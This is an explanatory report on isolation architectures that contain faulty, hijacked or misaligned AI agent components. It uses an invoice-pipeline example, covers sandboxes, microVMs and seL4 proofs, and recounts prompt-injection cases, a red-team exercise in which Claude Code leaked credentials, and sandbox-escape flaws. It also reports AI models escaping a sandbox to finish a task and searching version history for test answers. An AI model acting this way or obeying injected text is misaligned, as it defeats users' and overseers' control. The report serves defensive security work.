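# Isolation architectures for containing faulty or misaligned AI agent components

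## Agents, their components and the ways they fail

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, which involves opening files, running commands and sending requests over a network. An isolation architecture divides such a system into components and limits what each one can reach, so that a component that malfunctions, or that somebody has taken over, can damage only what it can reach. Designers of operating systems developed this idea in the 1960s and 1970s for computers that many people shared, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

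### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. The program around it, the scaffold (many companies say "harness"), does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with the arguments each accepts, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request with a tool name and arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool is "shell" and the arguments give a command that prints a file, along with the folder to run it in. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call.

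A tool call is only text until the scaffold executes it, so any check on an agent's actions can sit at that step or behind it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as two expressions:

aₜ ∼ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M is a memory that persists between tasks. The model uses p, Tr and M to produce the next action, a. The function h represents the environment. It takes the current state E and the action a, and returns a new state and an observation for the model. Training changes f, and careful prompting changes the text that f receives. Both change the odds of a bad action. Isolation changes h, so the model may still produce the same bad action, but the action can't affect anything out of its reach.

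### An invoice pipeline

Several agents can work in sequence, with each agent's output becoming the next one's input text. For example, a company might pay its suppliers through three agents. The reader opens supplier email and turns each invoice into a short record of the supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account and due date. The checker compares that record with the company's purchase orders and its list of known suppliers. The payer instructs the bank to pay the invoices that the checker has approved. Each agent has its own model loop. A sensible division of tools gives the mailbox to the reader, the company's records to the checker and the bank connection to the payer. The reader processes email from outsiders, a few of whom want money they are not owed.

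Splitting work among agents can improve security. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a sub-agent can keep untrusted material away from the main agent by returning structured facts instead of raw text. But the account also warns that if the main agent trusts another agent's output more than a raw tool result, an attacker who can influence that other agent benefits from the extra trust.

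### Where the parts run

The parts of an agent rarely all run on the same computer. Codex's scaffold runs on the user's machine, while the model usually runs on a remote server that the scaffold reaches over HTTP. The user can configure the scaffold to use a different server. Codex also has a sandbox, which restricts what the programs inside it can read, change or contact, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

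Other designs have moved the scaffold out of the sandbox over time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the scaffold, the session log and the space where model-written code ran in a single container, a type of sandbox. The container also held access tokens, so a hostile instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose them. The engineers moved the scaffold out. It now calls the container like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting a string back, and the tokens are kept where generated code cannot reach them. In Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, Anthropic also moved the agent loop out of the sandbox but left code execution inside. It did so for a different reason: whenever the sandbox failed to start, the user had no working agent to ask for help.

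So when an agent is said to "run in a sandbox", often only the commands it issues are sandboxed, not the model or the scaffold. One stream of data also leaves the sandbox by design. Codex resends the conversation with each request, including the contents of any files the tools have read. Unless the invoice company runs its own model, its suppliers' bank details go to the model's provider, however tightly the mailbox tool is isolated.

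### Kernels, reference monitors and the trusted computing base

A process is a running program with its own region of memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system, with full control of the hardware, which it shares among processes. To open a file or a network connection, a process must send the kernel a request called a system call. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes every such request as a subject (such as a process) requesting an operation (such as reading) on an object (such as a file). A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, on which a second operating system can run with its own kernel.

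*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the standard account of how to police those requests. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The threat was a malicious but authorised user who could run his own programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is allowed. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

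Anderson checked a Honeywell computer against these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but it did not enforce this while the operating system was working on the program's behalf, which broke the rule that the monitor is always invoked. The operating system could itself be counted as the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and penetration teams had already broken through it.

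Anderson reasoned that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. That apparatus was later called the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on it, so different claims can have different TCBs. The claim that the reader cannot make a payment depends on the processor, whatever encloses the reader, and the program that guards the bank connection, but not on the reader's model. The claim that no invoice gets paid without a matching order depends on the checker. If the checker's model compares the invoice with the order, the TCB contains a language model, and nobody knows how to analyse a language model to Anderson's standard.

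Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned experience of this kind into eight design principles. Four decades later Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still teaching a university course from the original pages. Four of the eight bear directly on agents:

- Least privilege: every program and every user should have the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The reader needs the mailbox and has no use for the bank.
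- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering an earlier answer. If the payer keeps Monday's list of approved suppliers, striking a supplier off on Tuesday changes nothing.
- Fail-safe defaults: access rests on explicit permission, and anything not permitted fails. A mistake in a list of permissions soon shows up, because something legitimate stops working. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets things through, perhaps for years.
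- Least common mechanism: users should share as little machinery as possible, since each shared part is a possible path for information between them and a single point where one fault harms them all. A log that all three invoice agents write to and read from is such a part.

### Error, injection and misalignment

Suppose the reader hands on an invoice with the wrong bank account in it. There are three quite different explanations.

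An agent may simply make a mistake, such as misreading a digit in a poor scan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats mistakes separately from misuse and misalignment because they involve no adversary, so standard practices such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Security* that a badly worded request or the slow drift of a long conversation can lead an agent into dangerous actions even without an attacker.

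Somebody may also have hijacked the model. Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads that steers it to act for someone other than its user. It works because a model receives its instructions and its material as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model just predicts the next token and has no such separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully preventable. The 2025 EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which Chhabra and colleagues describe, is close to the invoice case. An email could cause the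 assistant to send out sensitive data with no action by the user, which broke the assumption that the assistant would treat an incoming message only as material to read.

Some instructions from outsiders are legitimate. An invoice, for example, is an instruction from an outsider ("pay this sum by the 30th") that the company wants its agents to act on. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection as occurring when the instruction behind an action came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. They concede that nobody has a dependable way to automate the judgement of whether an action serves the task.

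The last possibility is misalignment, where the model pursues something its operator did not intend, without an outsider's involvement. Siu and colleagues distinguish task drift, where an agent strays from its assigned task, from the more serious case of an agent acting on a goal it formed itself, such as avoiding shutdown. Anthropic reports milder cases in which Claude models escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. At the invoice company, a checker whose training rewarded clearing the queue might approve invoices without looking up the orders.

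Accidental errors, attacks and misalignment can be hard to tell apart from outside. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows a successful, authorised call. An isolation boundary doesn't need to distinguish these causes, because a reference monitor checks who is making a request, for what object and for which operation, but not why. If the component that reads documents has no route to the bank, its attempt to pay someone fails whether the cause was a smudged scan, a fraudster or the model's own aims. Similarly, credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever goes wrong inside.

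Defences that work on the model depend on the cause of the failure. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a hostile prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent stored credentials to an outside address. The model's safeguards check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. Limits on network traffic and readable files would have stopped the leak regardless of who entered the prompt. Even where model defences apply, some attacks still succeed. On one prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time with a hundred adaptive attempts.

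Because the boundary does not take the cause of a failure into account, it cannot catch every error. If the reader sends the checker a false account number in a properly formed record along the permitted path, the boundary lets it through.

### What the attacker controls

The cause matters again when someone has to decide how strong a boundary must be. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that flaws which open unwanted paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use doesn't include attempts to take those paths. A hole that honest errors would hit once in ten years is tolerable for a company worried only about errors. An attacker who knows of the hole can use it the same afternoon. Anderson made much the same complaint about the commercial systems of 1972, whose controls existed to contain accidents, and he had little faith in testing as a remedy. When a penetration team finds nothing, he wrote,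 the security of the system is simply unknown. (No team he knew of had yet found nothing.)

How much an attacker can do depends on what he controls, and the weakest position is control over only the text that a component reads. Siu and colleagues assume attackers of this kind, who can plant material in prompts, tool results and memory but cannot tamper with the model's training or the agent's code. The model may ignore the planted text, but David C advises designers to plan as if the attacker had direct access to every tool that the model can call. He passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a company wouldn't let a stranger who emails it make payments from its accounts, so the model that reads the stranger's email shouldn't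 be able to make them either.

A stronger assumption is that the model may issue any tool calls, in any order, over any length of time. This is the right assumption for a misaligned model or a fully successful injection. Filters on incoming text don't protect against misalignment, because a misaligned model can cause harm without receiving any hostile text. The scaffold still runs as programmed, so it can block calls to tools that are not on its list or payments above a set limit.

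An attacker who controls a component's code can remove those refusals. The attacker might gain control through a tampered software library or a corrupted tool. Siu and colleagues give the example of an ordering tool that diverts the goods and returns a false confirmation. Checks inside the component then give no protection, which leaves only the checks in the kernel, the virtual machine or the other components.

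For many agents the last two positions are nearly the same. A model with a shell tool can write and run a program, so whoever controls its choices also controls code inside the sandbox. The designer of a coding agent should assume this from the start. The invoice reader has no shell, which makes the scaffold's checks more useful, but they still depend on the security of the software around them. If the library that opens PDF attachments has an exploitable flaw, a malformed invoice can give its sender control of the reader's code before the model reads any of it.

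## What a sandbox separates, and what it has to trust

We can describe a sandbox boundary by the requests it mediates and by its trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must be correct for the boundary to hold. A request here is any attempt by the program inside the sandbox to reach something outside it.

Some common precautions do badly on the first question. Many scaffolds compare each shell command with a list of forbidden commands before running it. Such a list checks the wording of a command, and there are usually many ways to word a command that has the same effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a test of 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A sandbox checks at a lower level, when the running program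 requests a file or a connection, so the wording of the command makes no difference.

To compare the main kinds, suppose a malformed PDF has given its sender control of the invoice reader's code. The reader is allowed to write its records to one folder. The hijacked code tries to add a new bank account to the company's list of approved suppliers and to send the mailbox to the attacker's server.

### Rules in the host's own kernel

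The most lightweight sandbox adds rules to the kernel that already serves the program. On Linux, seccomp filters the system calls a process may make, and Landlock lets a process restrict itself, and any process it starts, to certain folders. Seatbelt is similar, but for macOS. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, starts a program in namespaces, which are private views of the file system, the network and the list of running processes. Containers also use namespaces, and add limits on memory and processor time. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) puts these mechanisms in one class because the program inside still shares the host's kernel.

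When the hijacked reader tries to open the supplier list, it makes a system call and the processor switches to the kernel. Under Landlock or Seatbelt, the kernel compares the path with its rules and returns an error. In a container, the lookup fails because the folder doesn't exist in the filesystem available to the program. Seccomp alone could not block access to this particular file, because its filter can check only the numbers passed with the call and can't use them to look up the file's name. A write to the permitted records folder succeeds, and the host kernel carries it out on the real disk.

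The connection to the attacker's server also fails if the program's private view of the network contains no route out. Most agents need some network access, though, so the kernel usually lets traffic out only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards it only to destinations on an egress allowlist.

The TCB is therefore the processor, the whole host kernel and the program that sets up the sandbox, plus the proxy for any claim about the network. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code. One machine runs only part of that code, but that part is still far larger than the system Anderson judged too large to analyse in 1972. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw in runc, the set-up program that starts containers on many platforms, which let a crafted container reach the host's files. The flaw broke the assumption that a new container starts without any leftover reference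 to a folder on the host.

### A kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is itself an ordinary process. gVisor's *Security Model* states that no system call passes straight through to the host, and that the Sentry has its own implementation of every call it supports. A bug in Linux's version of a call is unlikely to exist in the Sentry's version too.

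The reader's attempt to open the supplier list now goes to the Sentry. gVisor does not allow the Sentry to open host files directly, so the Sentry passes the request to the Gofer, a separate process that manages the container's files and has slightly more privilege. The supplier list isn't among those files, so the attempt fails. For a permitted record, the Gofer opens the file and returns a reference that the Sentry uses to write to it. Network traffic goes through the Sentry's own network code and leaves as packets on a virtual network card. Unless the operator enables host networking, the Sentry can't open a connection on the host. gVisor does not decide which destinations are allowed, so the operator has to set network policy outside the sandbox.

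An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry controls a process that is allowed only a short list of host calls, and would need a second bug to get further. The TCB still includes the Gofer, the hardware and the host kernel, though the attacker can reach less of the kernel. gVisor relies on the host to limit resource use and to defend against hardware side channels, such as timing differences that reveal another program's data. The design's drawbacks are that the Sentry must reimplement every kernel feature a program needs, and that some workloads run more slowly.

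Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents, their web browsers, a chat server and the model server in gVisor sandboxes. Some programs ran as root, the administrator account, but being root inside a sandbox doesn't give a program administrator access to the host. During the demonstration, one agent took a screenshot that its web interface couldn't display. It uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site and replied with the link. The upload was harmless, and it wasn't an isolation failure, since nobody had restricted where the agent could connect.

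### Virtual machines and microVMs

In a virtual machine, a hypervisor uses the processor's virtualization features to keep the guest operating system, including its kernel, in its own memory, and a program called the virtual machine monitor imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. On Linux the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel and few devices. According to Prasakis, AWS Lambda, AWS Fargate, and the agent-sandbox platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox all use Firecracker microVMs.

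Inside a virtual machine, the hijacked reader requests the supplier list from the guest kernel, but the list isn't on the virtual disk. Taking over the guest kernel wouldn't help, because a write leaves the guest only as a request to change a block on that disk. The virtual machine monitor turns that request into a change to a file that belongs to this one guest.

This gets more complicated when the agent needs real files. Claude Cowork shares the user's chosen folder with the guest, and can make it read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Something then has to check that each path stays inside the folder. Anthropic warns that this check must come after the system has resolved symbolic links (files that point to other files). Otherwise, a link inside the folder could lead out of it.

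A network request leaves the microVM as packets on its virtual network card, and the host's network code picks them up. In Vercel's product, a firewall on the host then allows or blocks the request. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that the firewall reads the requested host name from the unencrypted start of a connection, checks the name and the address against the customer's policy, and filters name lookups by the same policy. It can also add a password or key to a permitted request on its way out, so the secret never enters the microVM.

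The main gain is that the TCB no longer includes the guest kernel. Vercel (2026) assumes that hostile code fully controls that kernel. Vercel also runs a container inside each microVM but treats it as a convenience for developers, so it doesn't count an escape from the container into the guest as a breach. The TCB still includes the processor, KVM, the virtual machine monitor, any file-sharing program and, for network claims, the firewall. gVisor's developers argue that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer, since the host code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. They are defending a rival design, but the later failures at Vercel and DigitalOcean give their argument some support.

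### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. A runtime translates a module's instructions into machine code and confines every memory access to a block that belongs to the module. The format has no instruction for making a system call, so a module can affect anything outside itself only by calling functions that the surrounding program has supplied.

If the company compiled the reader to WebAssembly, it could supply only one function, which writes to the records folder. The attacker might corrupt the module's memory and redirect its behaviour, but a write to the supplier list would still fail because the runtime resolves every path relative to the records folder. The code also could not attempt a network connection, because it would have no function for networking.

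Here the TCB consists of the runtime, the supplied functions, the host kernel that carries out the runtime's own requests, and the processor. The runtime's compiler is a particular risk, since one wrong translation can let a module read memory outside its block. The main drawback is that programs have to be compiled for the format, which suits a small tool better than a coding agent that installs whatever packages it needs. Of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists, only Capsule relies on WebAssembly.

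The type of isolation (container, user-space kernel or microVM) seems to matter more than the specific product. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products on properties such as the attack surface they expose to the host, information leakage and vulnerability history. The three types differed clearly on every architectural measure, while products of the same type did not. The measurements cover the isolation engine but not the network filter that a vendor builds around it.

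### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2026 account covers three products, each with a different boundary. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Nothing runs on the user's machine, so the boundary protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another.

Claude Code needs access to the developer's own files and shell. At launch, the agent could read freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Most requests from a coding agent are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but a harmful request would appear among many that they were right to approve.

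Anthropic then added a sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default the agent can read files and write inside its workspace, but has no network access. It runs mostly without interruption within those limits, and permission prompts fell by 84%. A later feature, auto mode, uses a model to decide many of the remaining approvals. Auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, so Anthropic recommends it as an added layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

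Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. It therefore uses a full virtual machine with limits that don't depend on the user's judgement. Passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a session token with reduced rights that can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

### Why the credential exercise needed a boundary

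The February 2026 exercise, in which a pasted prompt got Claude Code to send out stored credentials, is a good test of these layers because most of them had nothing suspicious to detect. The employee received what looked like a colleague's request for a favour, with a prompt to paste. The prompt read like routine set-up instructions, and the theft was one of several steps.

The model was doing what the user wanted, so its safeguards had no deviation to detect, and a permission prompt would have gone to the person who had just been deceived. Training the model to be more suspicious might make it comply less often, but developers do ask agents to read configuration files and upload things, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it.

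That leaves the limits on readable files and on network traffic. Either would have been enough by itself, but of these, the default Claude Code sandbox applies only the network limit, since it lets the agent read files outside the workspace. A user can also waive the network limit by approving an exception. If the credentials file were hidden as well, the agent still couldn't read it after a user approved an exception by mistake.

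After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The agent loop inside or outside the machine

In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine and had no such process, so an attacker could not bypass the virtual machine this way.

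Anthropic later moved the loop to the host and describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent executes. This is true of the executed code, but the move added the scaffold to the TCB. The scaffold now runs with the host's privileges while it processes text from a model that may be under someone else's influence, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the scaffold is no longer confined to the guest.

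Tools on the user's machine that connect through the Model Context Protocol were also moved out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed local programs such as databases. Administrators now decide which ones to allow. A buyer told that "the agent runs in a virtual machine" should ask which of these parts still run inside it.

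Even a sound boundary makes the activity inside it harder to monitor. Companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch for signs of intrusion, and customers' security teams asked Anthropic why theirs could not monitor activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that contains Claude also blocks this software, which can detect only a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring. At the invoice company, a hijacked reader could search the mailbox inside its guest for an afternoon without setting off an alarm on the host.

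### Do the standard parts hold?

Anthropic concludes from its incidents that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held, while the software it had built around them failed. Its custom proxy let data leave through an approved domain. Outside researchers also reported three ways a downloaded project could run code in Claude Code before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Claude Code's design relied on project settings having no effect until the user consented.

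Other companies' network filters have failed as well. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* describes a case where the filter and the operating system matched the same name to different hosts. Hadad (2026) reports in *Cracks in the Bedrock* that code in Amazon's AgentCore sandbox could send data out through domain name lookups, which the isolation was supposed to make harmless. GitLab (2026) notes that in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an agent got out through a flaw in a package proxy on its allowlist.

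Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where sandboxed code can't reach it, but on October 12, 2026, the security company AIR published a way around it. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that the flaw lay in how servers handle digital certificates. An approved server could be made to contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so every connection through the firewall was permitted. This broke the assumption that an approved server contacts no other server on the sandbox's behalf. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix, and the flaw was still open when Smalley reported it. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

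So far this supports Anthropic, but three days later researchers published PwnEscape, a Linux kernel flaw that Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai had found during Vercel's million-dollar contest for breaking its sandbox. The flaw let a guest read host memory in Vercel's live service, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), though the researchers ran code on the host only in a laboratory. Blanco's *PwnEscape* (2026) locates the fault in the host's network code, not in KVM. The sandbox relied on that code to process packet information from a hostile guest safely, and the code failed to do so. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes a later demonstration against Firecracker itself.

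In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory on AMD* (2026) reported another case, in which researchers used a flaw in KVM to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from a guest. The host had AMD processors and allowed virtual machines to run inside virtual machines. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its container service could expose data left on a disk by one workload to another customer. This broke the assumption that each customer receives blank storage.

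Anthropic's statement was about its own deployments up to May 2026, and none of this contradicts it, but only half of it holds as a general rule. Custom filters do fail often, perhaps because fewer attackers have tested them and because they must interpret names and destinations that other software may interpret differently. Standard parts fail too, and the damage can be wider. A broken egress filter releases data that was already in the sandbox, while a broken hypervisor can expose data belonging to everyone else on the machine. The invoice company therefore has reason to keep few secrets in the reader's sandbox and to run the payer, which holds the bank credentials, on different hardware.

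Models can look for such flaws themselves, and Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses deliberately placed in containers. Years of attacks on a kernel provide evidence about the bugs people have already found. Formal verification is meant to provide something stronger, a proof about all the behaviour that a mathematical model of the kernel covers.

Even when a sandbox's boundary holds, an ordinary file written inside it can cause problems outside. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the case of a program on the host that later reads what a sandboxed agent has written.

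### Overhead and adoption

Isolation can also separate the tools of one assistant from each other. IsolateGPT, a research system, treats tools somewhat like apps on a phone and lets them interact only through defined interfaces that require permission. Rashidi reports that it added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. At that rate, an invoice that takes a minute to process would take up to 18 seconds longer, which a payments department would hardly notice, though a programmer waiting for each reply might.

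Inconvenience may be the larger obstacle. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38.2%) ran a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a startup community and a university course, and treats the results as an informal signal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary users could well be lower.

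The 33 current and former users complained most often about getting network connections to work and having to set up their tools again, followed by sharing files with the host. The network and file-sharing complaints concern the boundary, and making it more convenient usually means opening it a little. Prasakis's own microVM sandbox, SideKernel, automatically shares the current folder and forwards the guest's network ports to the host. Prasakis acknowledges that an agent can destroy anything in that folder or offer a malicious service to the host.

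### Isolating the model itself

The designs so far limit the effects of a model's output. In *Guillotine* (2025), James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali propose a hypervisor for the server that runs the model, because the model itself might be dangerous. They worry that such a model could study the hypervisor and the underlying hardware to subvert them later. They would therefore design the processor, memory, network card and storage together with the hypervisor, to reduce what a model can learn through side channels. If the software failed, operators would still have physical controls, such as switches that disconnect the network cables and a means of flooding the data centre.

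Guillotine is a proposal, and its TCB would include specially designed hardware. It addresses a different problem from a tool sandbox. To be useful, a confined model must still send its replies somewhere, and a scaffold may act on them. For example, the model could return a tool call that pays the wrong supplier, and whether the payment went through would depend on the checks around the payer.

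## What a proof of separation states

A proof about a kernel can cover every possible run, including attacks nobody has thought of, but whoever writes it must first specify exactly what the boundary is supposed to prevent. Total separation would be easy to specify but useless to the invoice company, because its agents have to pass records to one another.

### One machine that behaves like several

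*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) opens by criticizing the secure kernels of the day for enforcing a single policy over the whole machine, typically the military rule that information may flow up to a higher classification but never down. Some ordinary programs couldn't do their jobs under that rule. A print spooler, for example, has to run at the highest classification to read everybody's files, but then it can't delete a less secret file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing downwards. Designers exempted such programs from the rule and called them trusted processes. Security then depended on these programs as well as the kernel, but nobody had specified precisely what they had to do.

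Rushby proposed designing a secure system as if each component had its own computer, joined to the others only by known cables. In the invoice pipeline, cables would run from the reader to the checker and from the checker to the payer, but not from the reader to the payer. Security would depend partly on that missing cable and partly on the checker, which controls what goes through. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one shared machine, so that no component can detect the difference. The kernel has no policy of its own and supplies only the private machines, which Rushby calls regimes, and the declared cables between them.

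Traffic on a declared channel may still need to be checked. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. Packet headers have to bypass the encryption, and the software on the computer's side is too large to verify, so a small "censor" on the bypass checks that whatever passes looks like a header. Rushby claims only that a censor can reduce illicit traffic to an acceptable level. The kernel must ensure that data can reach the network only through the encryption or the censored bypass.

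A British military laboratory had already built such a kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory because its designers had left out almost every feature. Each regime had a fixed area of memory and ran until it yielded the processor. The designers also banned direct memory access (DMA), in which a device such as a disk controller reads and writes memory by itself, bypassing the hardware that confines programs.

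To prove that a kernel separates its regimes, Rushby compares the real machine with an imaginary private machine for each regime. When the kernel carries out an operation for the reader, the reader's part of the real machine must change exactly as its private machine would, and the checker's part must not change. Four more conditions apply the same idea to devices and to the choice of the next operation.

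The declared wires complicate this, since the reader is supposed to affect the checker. Rushby's solution is to cut the wires for the purposes of the proof. In software, a wire is a shared object X that one regime writes and another reads. The prover replaces X with X1 for the regime that writes and X2 for the regime that reads, and changes nothing else. If the regimes are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

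### Noninterference, with two invoice agents

The standard definition of complete isolation comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Component M does not interfere with component O if O's observations after any run equal its observations after the same run with M's actions deleted:

viewₒ(run(s₀, w)) = viewₒ(run(s₀, purgeₘ(w))), for every sequence of actions w

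Here s₀ is the starting state, and run(s₀, w) is the state the system reaches after performing w. The function purgeₘ deletes M's actions from the sequence, and viewₒ returns the part of a state that O can observe.

Suppose the invoice company is secretly planning a merger. On one machine it runs a reader, M, for the merger lawyers' invoices and another reader, O, for ordinary suppliers. Each reader stamps a serial number on every invoice it files. Let m stand for M filing an invoice and o for O filing one, and let O's view be the list of numbers on its own invoices. Take the run m, o, m, m, o:

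| | O's list after the full run | O's list with M's actions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counters | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| One shared counter | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |

With separate counters, the lists match in this run. One run doesn't prove that they match in every run, but two facts about single steps do. An m step never changes O's counter or list, and the effect of an o step on them depends only on their previous values. Deleting the m steps therefore leaves O's list the same, however long the run is. Proofs about real kernels also use conditions on single steps, which makes it unnecessary to search through all the runs.

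The equation does not hold when the counter is shared. Anyone with access to O's records can work out from the numbers 2 and 5 that M filed one invoice before O's first and two more before O's second, which shows how busy the merger lawyers are. O never opened M's files, and O and M were both entitled to use the counter, so a reference monitor that checked every access would have found nothing wrong.

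The equation also means that an attacker who takes over M cannot alter what O observes. Showing that M is protected from O requires a separate proof with the roles swapped.

The equation does not hold for the reader and the checker, because the reader's records are supposed to reach the checker. Later work therefore uses intransitive noninterference, under which information may flow only along permitted channels. The reader may influence the checker, and the checker may influence the payer, but the reader may influence the payer only through the checker. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, credits Rushby with an early machine-checked treatment of this version.

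These are all statements about a model. *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on the 1982 paper, distinguishes the model, which describes the system, from the policy, which sets its security requirements. Verification shows that the model satisfies the policy, but not that a computer in a data centre behaves like the model.

### seL4's chain of theorems

seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that provides little more than memory protection, messages, scheduling and access control, and leaves file systems and most drivers to ordinary programs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a chain of theorems that connects security properties to the code the processor runs.

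The developers proved functional correctness first, in 2009. They wrote a precise specification of the kernel's behaviour and proved that its C code never does anything the specification does not allow. This rules out buffer overflows and similar programming errors, but not flaws in the specification itself. If the specification had included a system call that let any program read any memory, the code would have implemented that call.

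The proof of integrity followed in 2011. It shows that, under the specification, a component can change only the state that its capabilities allow. A capability in seL4 is a kernel-held token that no program can forge, and it fixes which object its holder may use and how. A companion theorem shows that no component can gain authority beyond what the policy grants. If the reader has read-only access to the supplier list, no sequence of system calls will let it write to that list. The C code does only what the specification allows, so the result also holds for the code.

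Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added confidentiality in their 2013 paper *seL4*. They assume that all software outside the kernel is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the whole system's code and configuration. This attacker matches the strongest one described earlier, who controls a component's code.

Goguen and Meseguer's equation had to be adapted for seL4, which divides a secure system into partitions that take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. Every partition may know that schedule, so there is no point in hiding that the others had their turns. The seL4 theorem instead compares two copies of the machine. Suppose the copies agree on the scheduler's state and on the contents of every partition that may pass information to O, directly or through others, during the next n steps. Then after n steps O's contents are the same on both. O may know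 that M had a turn, but the contents of O's partition will be the same whether M holds three of the lawyers' invoices or thirty.

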